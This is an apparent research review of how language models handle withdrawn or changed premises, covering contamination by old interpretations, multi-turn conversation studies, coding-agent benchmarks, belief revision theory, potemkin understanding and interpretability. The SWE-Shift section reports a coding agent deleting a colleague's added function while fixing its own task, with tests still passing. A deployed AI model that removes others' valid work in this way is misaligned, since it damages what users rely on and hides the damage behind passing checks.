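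### Measuring what the old interpretation leaves behind

To measure these traces, Gemini-2.5-Pro read each final answer and scored how much of the abandoned interpretation remained in its wording, meaning or structure. Lin and colleagues call this old-hypothesis contamination. They also give an idealised formula:

score = max(0, support for the old interpretation − support for the clarified one)

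Many patches mostly follow the clarification but keep part of the old version. Taken literally, the formula would give such answers zero. The judge instead looked for any remaining trace of the old version, which suits the purpose better.

The table shows the results by type of task. The figures for success and traces come from conversations in which the ambiguous request came first, and the last two columns come from a separate experiment.

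| Task | Success | Average trace score | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

Coding tasks left about twice as many traces of the withdrawn assumption as writing tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early guess about a program becomes part of its interfaces and data structures, while a writer can change a sentence without touching the rest of the text. The coding tasks may simply have been harder, and the researchers warn that structural traces in code are especially difficult to measure.

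Some averages elsewhere in the study exceed 1, so the trace score isn't a percentage. If the judge scored in whole numbers, an average of 0.256 means at most 25.6% of the coding answers contained any trace. But 75.6% failed, so at least half of all coding answers failed without a trace the judge could find. Holding on to the old interpretation would then explain only a minority of the failures.

The last two columns show that most answers both acknowledged the correction and revised their work, but some did only one. In coding, between 7.1% and 13.6% of the answers must have acknowledged the correction without revising. In writing, at least 10.3% revised without acknowledging it, much like the silent repairs of impossible problems.

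Gemini-2.5-Pro marked its own answers as well as Flash's, which is a weakness. It gave Flash the higher success rates, so it showed no obvious bias towards its own answers. But a model that misses an old assumption when writing an answer may miss it again when marking one. Lin and colleagues call for human marking and for tests on other model families.

### Telling the model to start again

If old assumptions cause the failures, explicitly telling the model to drop them should help. After the clarification, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified requirement. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the trace score fell from 0.100 to zero.

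The experiments of this kind used only 200 trials in total. The two success rates would fit 7 and 11 successes out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with the instruction, nearly three quarters of the answers were unsuccessful.

The researchers then compared four policies for handling an ambiguous request. In the two-phase policy, the model first settles the open questions, then writes an answer starting from the clarified request.

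| Policy | Committed to a wrong interpretation | Average trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two phases | 0% | 0 |

A model that asks before it answers has little chance to commit to a wrong interpretation, so the zeros in the middle column are unsurprising. The difference in traces between the last two rows is more interesting because it suggests that asking isn't enough if the model doesn't also rebuild. But the figures are consistent with groups of only about ten trials. Lin and colleagues present both experiments as small checks of their explanation, not as evidence that a prompt solves the problem.

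Keeping better notes didn't remove the traces either. When the model worked from a summary of the conversation, success rose from 43.2% to 48.7%, but the trace score also rose, from 0.177 to 0.228. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled. A single running record of the task raised the trace score to 0.295. Asking the model to keep several interpretations in play raised it to 1.029, though some of those traces may be mentions of an interpretation the model was considering.

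Neither experiment measured whether models kept the parts that were still right when they rebuilt an answer. A model told to discard its assumptions might also discard sound work, such as the rounding rule in the greenhouse program. Park and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, since the models they tested often dropped a correct answer after losing one of the reasons for it. When the researchers asked the models to judge independently, without assuming that the answer should change, accuracy on these cases rose by only 1.8 points on average. Asking the models to verify the previous answer raised accuracy on these cases by 0.8 points but lowered it by 1.7 points on cases where the answer should have changed.

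### Models that get lost in conversation

In a larger study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had already found that a model's early guesses make its later answers worse. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which suggests an answer of 3 hours. If the user then adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

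Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the researchers put all the reworded pieces into a single message.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, which let them separate ability from consistency. A model's near-best result on an instruction fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its near-best and near-worst results more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied a great deal from run to run. They tended to answer too early, fill gaps with guesses and then rely on their own wrong answers.

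Their most useful comparison for telling patches from rebuilds involves a final message that repeats all the earlier information. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the information arrived piece by piece, and 76.6% when the final message was added. It scored 90.9% when the same list was the first and only message. The model had all the information in the last two cases, so the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers, probably caused most of the gap between them.

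### Changes that the user accepts or rejects

In Laban and colleagues' work, users only added information. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also covers users who change a stated detail or switch tasks. The researchers built these conversations from problems with known answers. The user gives a false detail early on and later corrects it to match the original problem, so the original answer key still applies. After six changes, two of which corrected a detail, GPT-5.5's score on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%.

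The results on software tasks were less clear. GPT-5.5's score fell from 86% to 80%, a difference of only three of the 50 tasks. GPT-5.1's fell from 72% to zero, but the model often ran out of permitted tool calls, so the zero doesn't show that it kept to an old request.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a change from the effect of a longer conversation. In one problem, a user is buying 4 bags for a total of $300, then suggests buying 2. The answer becomes $150 if the user accepts the change and remains $300 if the user rejects it. A control conversation of the same length discusses the number of bags without proposing a change. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models on 414 tasks.

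| Extra messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| Clarification only | 51.0% |
| Change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| Change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Most of the 5.5-point drop after an accepted change also occurs when the user changes nothing, so a tester without the control would blame the change for the whole drop. The rejected change lowered scores more, although the model only had to carry on as before. Some odd results don't show in the averages. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% on coding tasks both with no extra messages and after an accepted change, but only 58% after clarification.

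Chen and colleagues also checked the new errors for leftover details. These errors were tasks that a model solved without the extra messages but failed with them. After a rejected change, the rejected detail appeared in 59.6% of these errors. After an accepted change, the old detail appeared in 31.0% of them, and in 47.9% of those in mathematics. An answer can mention an old detail without relying on it, so these figures don't count patches exactly, but they do show that the problem extends beyond the Gemini models in the Meta study.

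### Coding agents with work in progress

The hardest recent test, *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), interrupts coding agents partway through a task. It saves the agent's progress and continues from two identical copies, one left undisturbed and one in which something changes, such as the user's goal, a colleague's code or a tool the agent depends on. To succeed after the change, the agent must meet the new requirements and preserve earlier work that is still valid.

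All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra fell from 67.4% to 24.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 62.0% to 18.3%. In one case, a colleague had added a function to Django, a web framework. GPT-5.6 Sol used the function at first, then deleted it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests still passed, as the old test did in the greenhouse example.

Some failures are not patches, because after a change the agent must also pass extra checks, including whether it looked at up-to-date evidence. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original checks but failed partly because it hadn't consulted a source again after the point where the rules required it. The fall in scores therefore reflects both reliance on old assumptions and incomplete checking.

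The strongest systems did worse when the change came late than when it came early. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on both copies was about 20 points lower for changes near the end of the schedule than for those near the start. This fits the idea that finished work makes rebuilding harder, but a few weaker systems did slightly better with late changes.

Giving a model requirements in stages does not necessarily hurt its performance when later requirements only add to earlier ones. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models software tasks in which every earlier requirement stayed in force. Average success was 40.3% when the models received all the requirements at once and 51.6% when they received them in stages, perhaps because they could concentrate on one part at a time. Even so, 11.4% of the requirements that had been met failed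 a later check.

### Old conversation and old code

An agent that continues after a change has to deal with both the old conversation and its old work. *SWE-Shift* tests the effect of removing the conversation. The researchers gave five systems a notice of the change, then added a fresh view of the current files, and finally deleted the dialogue from before the change. For four of the five, deleting the dialogue helped more than either earlier step. Together, the three steps raised the rate of success on both copies by 6.0 to 8.7 points, but only to between 10.9% and 17.5%, with the old code still in the workspace.

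In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the old work instead. Their agents read the whole history of a request, including any withdrawn requirements, and then started on a fresh copy of the code. Average success was 78.8% when the request contained only the final requirements, 81.1% when a later message replaced an old requirement, and 80.3% when one cancelled a temporary requirement. Reading an obsolete requirement did not visibly reduce average success, although the test covered only five software tasks.

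The averages hide some failures. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the plain request, it failed with at least one of four equivalent histories. But an agent with a 10% chance of failing each run would fail at least one of four runs about 34% of the time. The history with the most failures, 19, withdrew nothing and only repeated the final requirements.

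## What a pass or a failure shows about understanding

A test of this kind produces a set of right and wrong answers. To get from there to a claim about understanding, a tester needs several further premises, and any of them can be false. A failure shows that a model doesn't understand a subject only if all of these hold:

1. The model took in the changed assumption and had good reason to accept it.
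2. The altered questions are no harder than the originals in any other way.
3. The marking is right.
4. A person who understood the subject would have passed.

A pass shows that the model does understand only if the marking is right and two more premises hold:

5. The model could not have recalled the answers or learned how to pass this kind of test.
6. Success on these questions carries over to the rest of the subject.

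Researchers also disagree about what understanding is. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the debate, a machine can understand by one definition but not by another, such as one that requires a satisfactory internal model of the world. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding purely by the quality of the answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding a subject means seeing how its parts connect, which lets a person predict what would follow if something changed. Removing an assumption tests that ability directly, so the method fits their account best.

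### Doubt, difficulty and rarity

A comprehension check shows that a model has understood a changed assumption, but not that the model has any reason to believe it. If a prompt states as fact that a common painkiller is safe at ten times the usual dose, a good assistant should object. A tester would see an answer that keeps the usual dose as a reversion, but it would be the right answer to give a real user. Testers can avoid most of this problem by saying that the change is hypothetical, for example with the word "suppose", because the model then only has to accept it for the sake of the question.

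Differences in difficulty are harder to remove. The altered task may need more steps, or it may need the same steps in a form that the model has rarely practised. Lack of practice partly explains GPT-4's low scores in base 9, since worked examples raised them so much. A low score on a rare version of a task shows that the model's skill is less general than it seemed, but not that the skill was only recall.

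### Children, astronomers and the shape of the Earth

People often absorb a new fact without reworking what they already believed. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, asked American first-, third- and fifth-graders about the Earth's shape. Many said that the Earth is round but also that it has an edge people could fall off, which looks like a patch.

Vosniadou and Brewer argued instead that most of the children were consistent, but were picturing an Earth that the questioner hadn't imagined. According to *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*, a popular summary of the study, 12 of the 60 children thought that people live on a flat surface inside a hollow ball. Another eight believed in two Earths, a flat one underfoot and a round one in the sky. A child with either picture can say without contradiction that the Earth is round and that people live on flat ground.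 If this is right, the children had reorganised their beliefs around a wrong model, and a tester who marked each answer separately would have missed it.

Later researchers suspected that the questions were at fault. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers’ representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, gave a French version to 44 professional astronomers and astronomy students. The table shows four of the questions. Some astronomers gave more than one answer.

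| Question | Answer marked as scientific | Commonest answer marked as unscientific |
|---|---|---|
| What is the shape of the Earth? | round like a ball (19) | oval like a flattened ball (24) |
| Where do people live? | all around the Earth (17) | only on top of the Earth (29) |
| What is below the Earth? | sky or space (16) | ground (17) |
| Does the Sun move? | no (6) | yes (36) |

The Earth really is slightly flattened, and the Sun does move through the galaxy, so astronomers lost marks for knowing more than the question required. Over 40% of their answers about the Earth counted as unscientific. Even when Nobes and colleagues used each astronomer's most scientific answers, only 18 of 42 were classed as having a scientific model of the Earth. On the four comparable questions, the astronomers averaged 2.48 scientific answers, while a group of six- and seven-year-olds averaged 3.25 on a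 clearer version that asked them to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship.

The same check would be useful for tests of AI models. If several geometers fail a set of questions about the hyperbolic plane, the wording or the answer key needs fixing. This check would probably have caught the disputed answer about the feather in Aristotle's world.

### How people respond to awkward evidence

Adults protect their theories too. In *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) list seven ways people respond to evidence that conflicts with a theory, and people give up the theory only in the last. Their experiment concerned the theory that a meteor caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs at the end of the Cretaceous period. The conflicting evidence was that a layer of clay from that time took 10,000 years to form, while the theory implied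 a few years at most. The replies in the table are invented.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | (goes on describing the impact) |
| Reject it | "They must have dated the clay wrongly." |
| Exclude it | "The theory is about extinctions, not clay." |
| Set it aside for now | "Someone will explain that eventually." |
| Reinterpret it | "Rivers went on washing the dust into the sea." |
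| Change a detail of the theory | "The dust took longer to settle than we thought." |
| Change theories | "Then it was probably volcanoes." |

The 64 students in the experiment first read seven pieces of evidence for the meteor theory, then one piece against it. Half also read about a rival theory based on volcanoes. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the meteor theory fell by an average of 0.97 among students who knew of the rival and 0.72 among those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Stronger evidence against the theory didn't persuade students more than weaker evidence did. Of the 16 students who rejected the stronger evidence, in which two independent methods gave the same age, seven attacked one method and ignored the other.

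Ignoring half the evidence is a mistake, but keeping the theory was reasonable, because one unfavourable result rarely outweighs seven favourable ones and an impact is still the leading explanation of the extinction. A test that failed every student who kept the theory would have misclassified many of them as unable to reason.

Comparisons between people and AI models also suggest that the amount of revision is a poor measure. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), AI systems changed their written theories 42% more than people did after seeing new evidence, measured by how much the meaning of the text changed. But people revised more when their earlier predictions had been further off, and the AI systems showed no such pattern.

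*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) compares models with an ideal learner rather than with people. Suppose parcels up to 10 kg arrive on time and three heavier ones arrive late. Someone who suspects a separate rule for heavy parcels will expect a delay at 11 kg but not at 9 kg. After three similar exceptions, 14 language models moved their predictions only 9% to 43% as far as the ideal learner did. Even an ideal learner that initially gave the separate rule only a 0.5% chance would have moved more than 80% as far. The models' predictions also showed no jump at the boundary, and they shifted for cases well outside the new rule. Changing predictions too little where the rule applies and too much elsewhere is harder to defend than the students' caution.

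### Whether patching is a fault

The students' caution has a counterpart in logic in the principle of minimal change, which is to give up as few beliefs as possible. This principle is central to AGM, the standard theory of belief change, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

Taken literally, this principle can favour a patch. Suppose someone believes that Sam has a key to the hall and has concluded from this alone that Sam is on the safety list. The reason for thinking that Sam has a key then turns out to be worthless. AGM treats a person's beliefs as a single set and doesn't record which beliefs came from which. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, notes this among the criticisms of the theory. AGM therefore allows the person to give up the belief about the key but keep the one about the list, which is the smaller change.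 Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, store the reasons for each belief. Such a system would drop both beliefs, unless it had another reason to think Sam was on the list.

Answer keys for removal tests follow Doyle's approach, which drops any conclusion that has lost its support. A model that kept such a conclusion would be marked wrong even if it had followed the principle of minimal change, which is to give up as few beliefs as possible. The tester should therefore tell the model to keep only what still has support.

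AGM also permits the opposite extreme. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) describes a strategy called full-meet belief change. When a new belief contradicts the old ones, the reasoner keeps only the new belief and what follows from it. The invented Model C behaved much like this. The principle of minimal change is meant to prevent such needless loss of old beliefs.

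*From Doyle to AGM* also criticises AGM for assuming that new information should always be accepted. Real evidence can be wrong, and even when it is right it seldom shows which belief to give up. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that people test their beliefs against experience as a connected whole, so they can keep any one belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of the others, and no belief is immune from revision. The gauge reading in the beam problem likewise left the models to choose which belief to give up.

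Quine's argument makes it hard to call any single repair irrational, but some repairs are better than others. In the 1970s, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell better repairs from worse ones. He divided a research programme into a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. Adjusting the belt is good science if it leads to new predictions that come true, and a bad sign if it only explains away each failure.

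Astronomy has an example of each. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, astronomers tried the same repair and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

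In the *DiscoverPhysics* world with invisible particles, the right repair was to keep the law and infer unseen matter, as astronomers did when they predicted Neptune. In the failed runs that the researchers analysed, the agents changed the law instead. So a model can also fail by changing something too central.

Whether a patch is a fault therefore depends on the prompt. If the tester stipulates that the parallel postulate is false, the model has to give up that belief, and it contradicts itself if it still uses Pythagoras's theorem. Quine's argument doesn't excuse this answer, because the model hasn't changed anything else to make the theorem true again. If the prompt only gives evidence that conflicts with the core theory, keeping the theory may be the better answer. The tester should then judge whether the repair is consistent and predicts anything new, and whether the model states it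 openly.

### Recall, and practice on published tests

A model can pass without working anything out if the altered case is already familiar, as hyperbolic geometry and Aristotle's physics are. It may recall an existing account of that case.

Once a test is published, a developer can also generate thousands of similar problems and train a model on them, as researchers have done with problems in which a premise is withdrawn or a fact is missing. This training may teach a useful habit, but it makes the model's next score weaker evidence of a general ability, because the model may have improved mostly on similar problems, as Park and colleagues found.

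The best defence against a model passing from memory is to generate rules that nobody has written about, after the model's training has ended, and use a program to work out what follows from them. The model may still have practised the general format, so a tester can vary that too, for example by asking for a proof in one question, a number in another and the flaw in a finished argument in a third.

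### A prediction of restructuring that failed

Better answers after a restriction can also look like evidence that a model has reorganised its thinking. Jehu-Appiah (2026) tested his own explanation of this kind in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*. In an earlier study, he had forbidden models to use the verb "to be" and found that they did better on some reasoning tasks and worse on others. He suggested that the cause was cognitive restructuring, because a model that can't write "the cause is X" would have to spell out how the cause works.

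In the new study, released in April 2026, he added two comparisons. One was a prompt to check assumptions and consider alternatives. The other was a ban on 20 filler words such as "very", "really" and "just". These words have no logical function, so under his theory, banning them should make little or no difference. Six models answered 130 questions of seven types, four times under each instruction. The table covers replies that fully complied with the instruction.

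| Extra instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Avoid the verb "to be" | 86.7% |
| Check assumptions and alternatives | 87.2% |
| Avoid the verb "to have" | 88.4% |
| Avoid 20 filler words | 89.7% |

The ban expected to have no effect helped most, while the one expected to force the deepest rethinking helped least. The earlier study had also found that the effects of banning "to be" were correlated across models, but in the new study the average correlation between models was almost zero (0.005).

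Jehu-Appiah says the results contradicted every prediction of the theory, which is a slight overstatement. He made seven predictions about whether banning "to be" would raise or lower scores on a type of task, and five were right. But coin flips would get at least five right about 23% of the time, and the theory can't explain why the filler words mattered.

His simpler explanation is that any such ban pushes a model away from its usual fluent phrasing and makes it monitor what it writes. He thought of this after seeing the results and presents it as a hypothesis for others to test. It doesn't fit every model, since GPT-4o-mini did worse under all three word bans than with no extra instruction. The prompt about checking assumptions banned no words and still helped, so perhaps almost any added instruction to take care would help.

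A premise-removal test should include a control in which the tester deletes an irrelevant premise. If the model's answers change as much in this control as when the tester deletes a core assumption, the change is no evidence that the model has traced which conclusions depend on which premises. A control that only rewords the premises would miss this, because it leaves them all in place.

### Potemkin understanding

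Even if a model derives its answers honestly, a tester can ask only a few of the possible questions. Teachers have the same problem with students. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam is good enough for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

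They make this precise with what they call a keystone set. Let *c* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let *f* be any interpretation that a person might actually have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone set if it is as small as possible and

if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

Any person who gets every keystone question right has understood the concept, but this guarantee covers only the ways people interpret it. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, get every keystone question right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

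Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they misjudged whether something was an example of the concept in roughly 24% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. They failed to produce a suitable example in 23% to 62% of cases and failed to edit one correctly in 29% to 52%. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem by rhyming "out" with "soft". When asked separately, it said that the two words don't rhyme.

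A model that patches its answer states the new assumption correctly but fails to apply it, just as it does with the definition. The results therefore support testing many consequences of the new assumption instead of asking a model to explain what the change means.

One objection is that people do this too. Students memorise definitions and standard problems, pass the exam and then can't use the idea, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. The study doesn't show that its definitions form a keystone set for people, and it reports no human scores on the tasks. The researchers say only that people who understood the concepts would not make mistakes like the ones in their examples. They also double the error rates for recognising examples so that guessing scores 1. This makes a published rate of 0.57 look worse than it is, since only 28.5% of the answers were wrong.

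The objection refutes the claim that no person could give such a combination of answers. It doesn't refute the main argument, because an exam designed around human mistakes may still miss the mistakes that models make. To show that models differ from people here, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly.

### How many questions are enough

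Leyton-Brown and Shoham deal with the same problem by sampling. By their definition, a model understands a subject if its average score on questions about it is high, say at least 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, say less than once in 1,000 questions. "I don't know" is sometimes an acceptable answer. The tester draws questions at random and calculates how confident they can be from the results.

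The numbers are sobering. Suppose a model gives a ridiculous answer with probability *r*. The chance that it gives none in *n* random questions is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

A short test can show that a model patches, but it takes a much longer one to show that it hardly ever does. If a model patches at a rate of *r* = 0.001, its chance of getting through *n* questions without patching falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,000. The invented Model B got all eight questions about the hyperbolic plane right, but a model that gets 31% of such questions wrong would also get all eight right about 5% of the time.

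Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that asking for explanations could reduce the number of questions a tester needs, because a good explanation implies the answers to many similar questions. The results on potemkin understanding weaken this suggestion, since the models tested often explained a concept correctly and then misapplied it. The tester also has to decide what the subject includes. A model that never errs in Euclidean geometry but always fails in the hyperbolic plane may understand plane geometry as most people use it, but not how its theorems depend on its postulates.

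### When another model does the marking

Thousands of open-ended answers are too many for people to mark, so researchers often use AI judges. When a test removes an assumption, the judge also has to work out which conclusions depended on it, so it can make the same mistakes as the model it is marking. Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is less likely when both judges were trained on similar text.

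A model's answers can even contradict each other. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same models to classify the result in a new session. GPT-4o's classification contradicted its own attempt in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini's did in about 1%. Either the attempt or the classification was wrong in each of these cases, and a tester who saw only the classification couldn't tell which.

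Simple programs also make mistakes. Jehu-Appiah's program for finding banned filler words flagged "rather" in "rather than" and "just" in "just as". When he checked 29 of its flags by hand, only eight were real violations. A tester can similarly check an AI judge by mixing in answers that contain a known patch and counting how many it catches. Where possible, it is safer to ask for a number or a proof that a program can check.

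### Evidence from inside the models

All of these difficulties arise because the tester sees only answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the calculations inside a model instead, and Beckmann and Queloz use findings from this field to argue that some models do more than repeat patterns in text.

Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board or the rules. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity. They then changed that activity to represent a different board, for example with a black disc turned white. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is close to replacing a premise inside the model, since the legal moves depend on the position. Near the end of a game, however, the model seems to rely less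 on this internal board, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are enough by then.

Another small model learned to add on a "clock" with 113 numbers. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 126, which is one full turn of 113 plus 13, so the answer is 13. At first the model memorised the sums it had seen and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get almost all the new ones right as well. The researchers found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle. For the number *a*, in the simplest case, the angle is

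*A* = 360° × *a* / 113

If *B* is the angle for the other number, the model adds the two with the school formulas

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

The model then scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to the total. The right answer, 13, scores 1 on this circle, but 12 and 14 score about 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. The model therefore repeats the calculation on circles that turn at different speeds. Wrong answers that score high on one circle score low on others, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

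Beckmann and Queloz count this as understanding of a principle, because one compact method replaced a long list of facts. Yet the model would fail the simplest replacement test, which is to change the size of the clock. On a clock with 100 numbers, 55 + 71 is 26, but the clock's size is fixed in the model's weights, and the model has no way to take a new size as input. Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding crystallised, as opposed to fluid understanding, which is the ability to find a new principle when a problem requires one. A failure after a premise changes may therefore show only that the model lacks fluid understanding.

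Beckmann and Queloz describe large language models as a "motley mix" in which sound methods, rules of thumb and memorised text all contribute to the same answer. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that estimated the sum at roughly 92 and others that computed its final digits, then combined the results to get 95. Good answers, even across many questions, therefore can't show which mechanisms produced them.

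A model that fails the test may have the right method but be using the wrong one. Researchers found a circuit that evaluates syllogisms by their logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the content can overwhelm it. A model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a similar argument about edible fruit. Core assumptions are usually things everyone believes, so replacing one often produces premises as odd as these.

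No tester can ask a model every question, so knowing its mechanism helps to predict its answers to the ones left unasked. A model that stored the sums it had seen will fail on new ones, while the model that adds angles will still answer correctly. Leyton-Brown and Shoham argue that if a model answers well across the whole subject, we learn nothing more about its understanding from its inner workings. This would be persuasive if a tester could ask every question.

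So far, though, the clearest results come from small models with narrow tasks, and a circuit for one task is weak evidence of how a large model handles a removed postulate. When researchers removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few specific inputs, it largely stopped reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically. Testing a model trimmed in this way might make the two kinds of evidence easier to combine. If it could still work out the consequences of a changed assumption, recall would be a much less likely explanation.

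### How quickly a verdict can date

Beckmann and Queloz use the ARC-AGI tests as their main evidence on fluid understanding, because the solver has to discover an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. They judged that language models at the time usually did poorly at this. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, puts the solver in interactive environments whose rules it must work out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the environments when the test came out in March 2026, while leading models scored under 1%.

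Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Anyone who concluded in March that language models can't learn unfamiliar rules would have been wrong before the end of the year. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's verdict that current models don't understand any substantial subject was likewise about the models of 2024.

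The higher scores don't show how the models solved the environments, and practice on similar ones may have helped. Scores also depend heavily on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so its shortfall of almost 30 points on the standard test came from the setup and not from a fixed limit on what it could work out.
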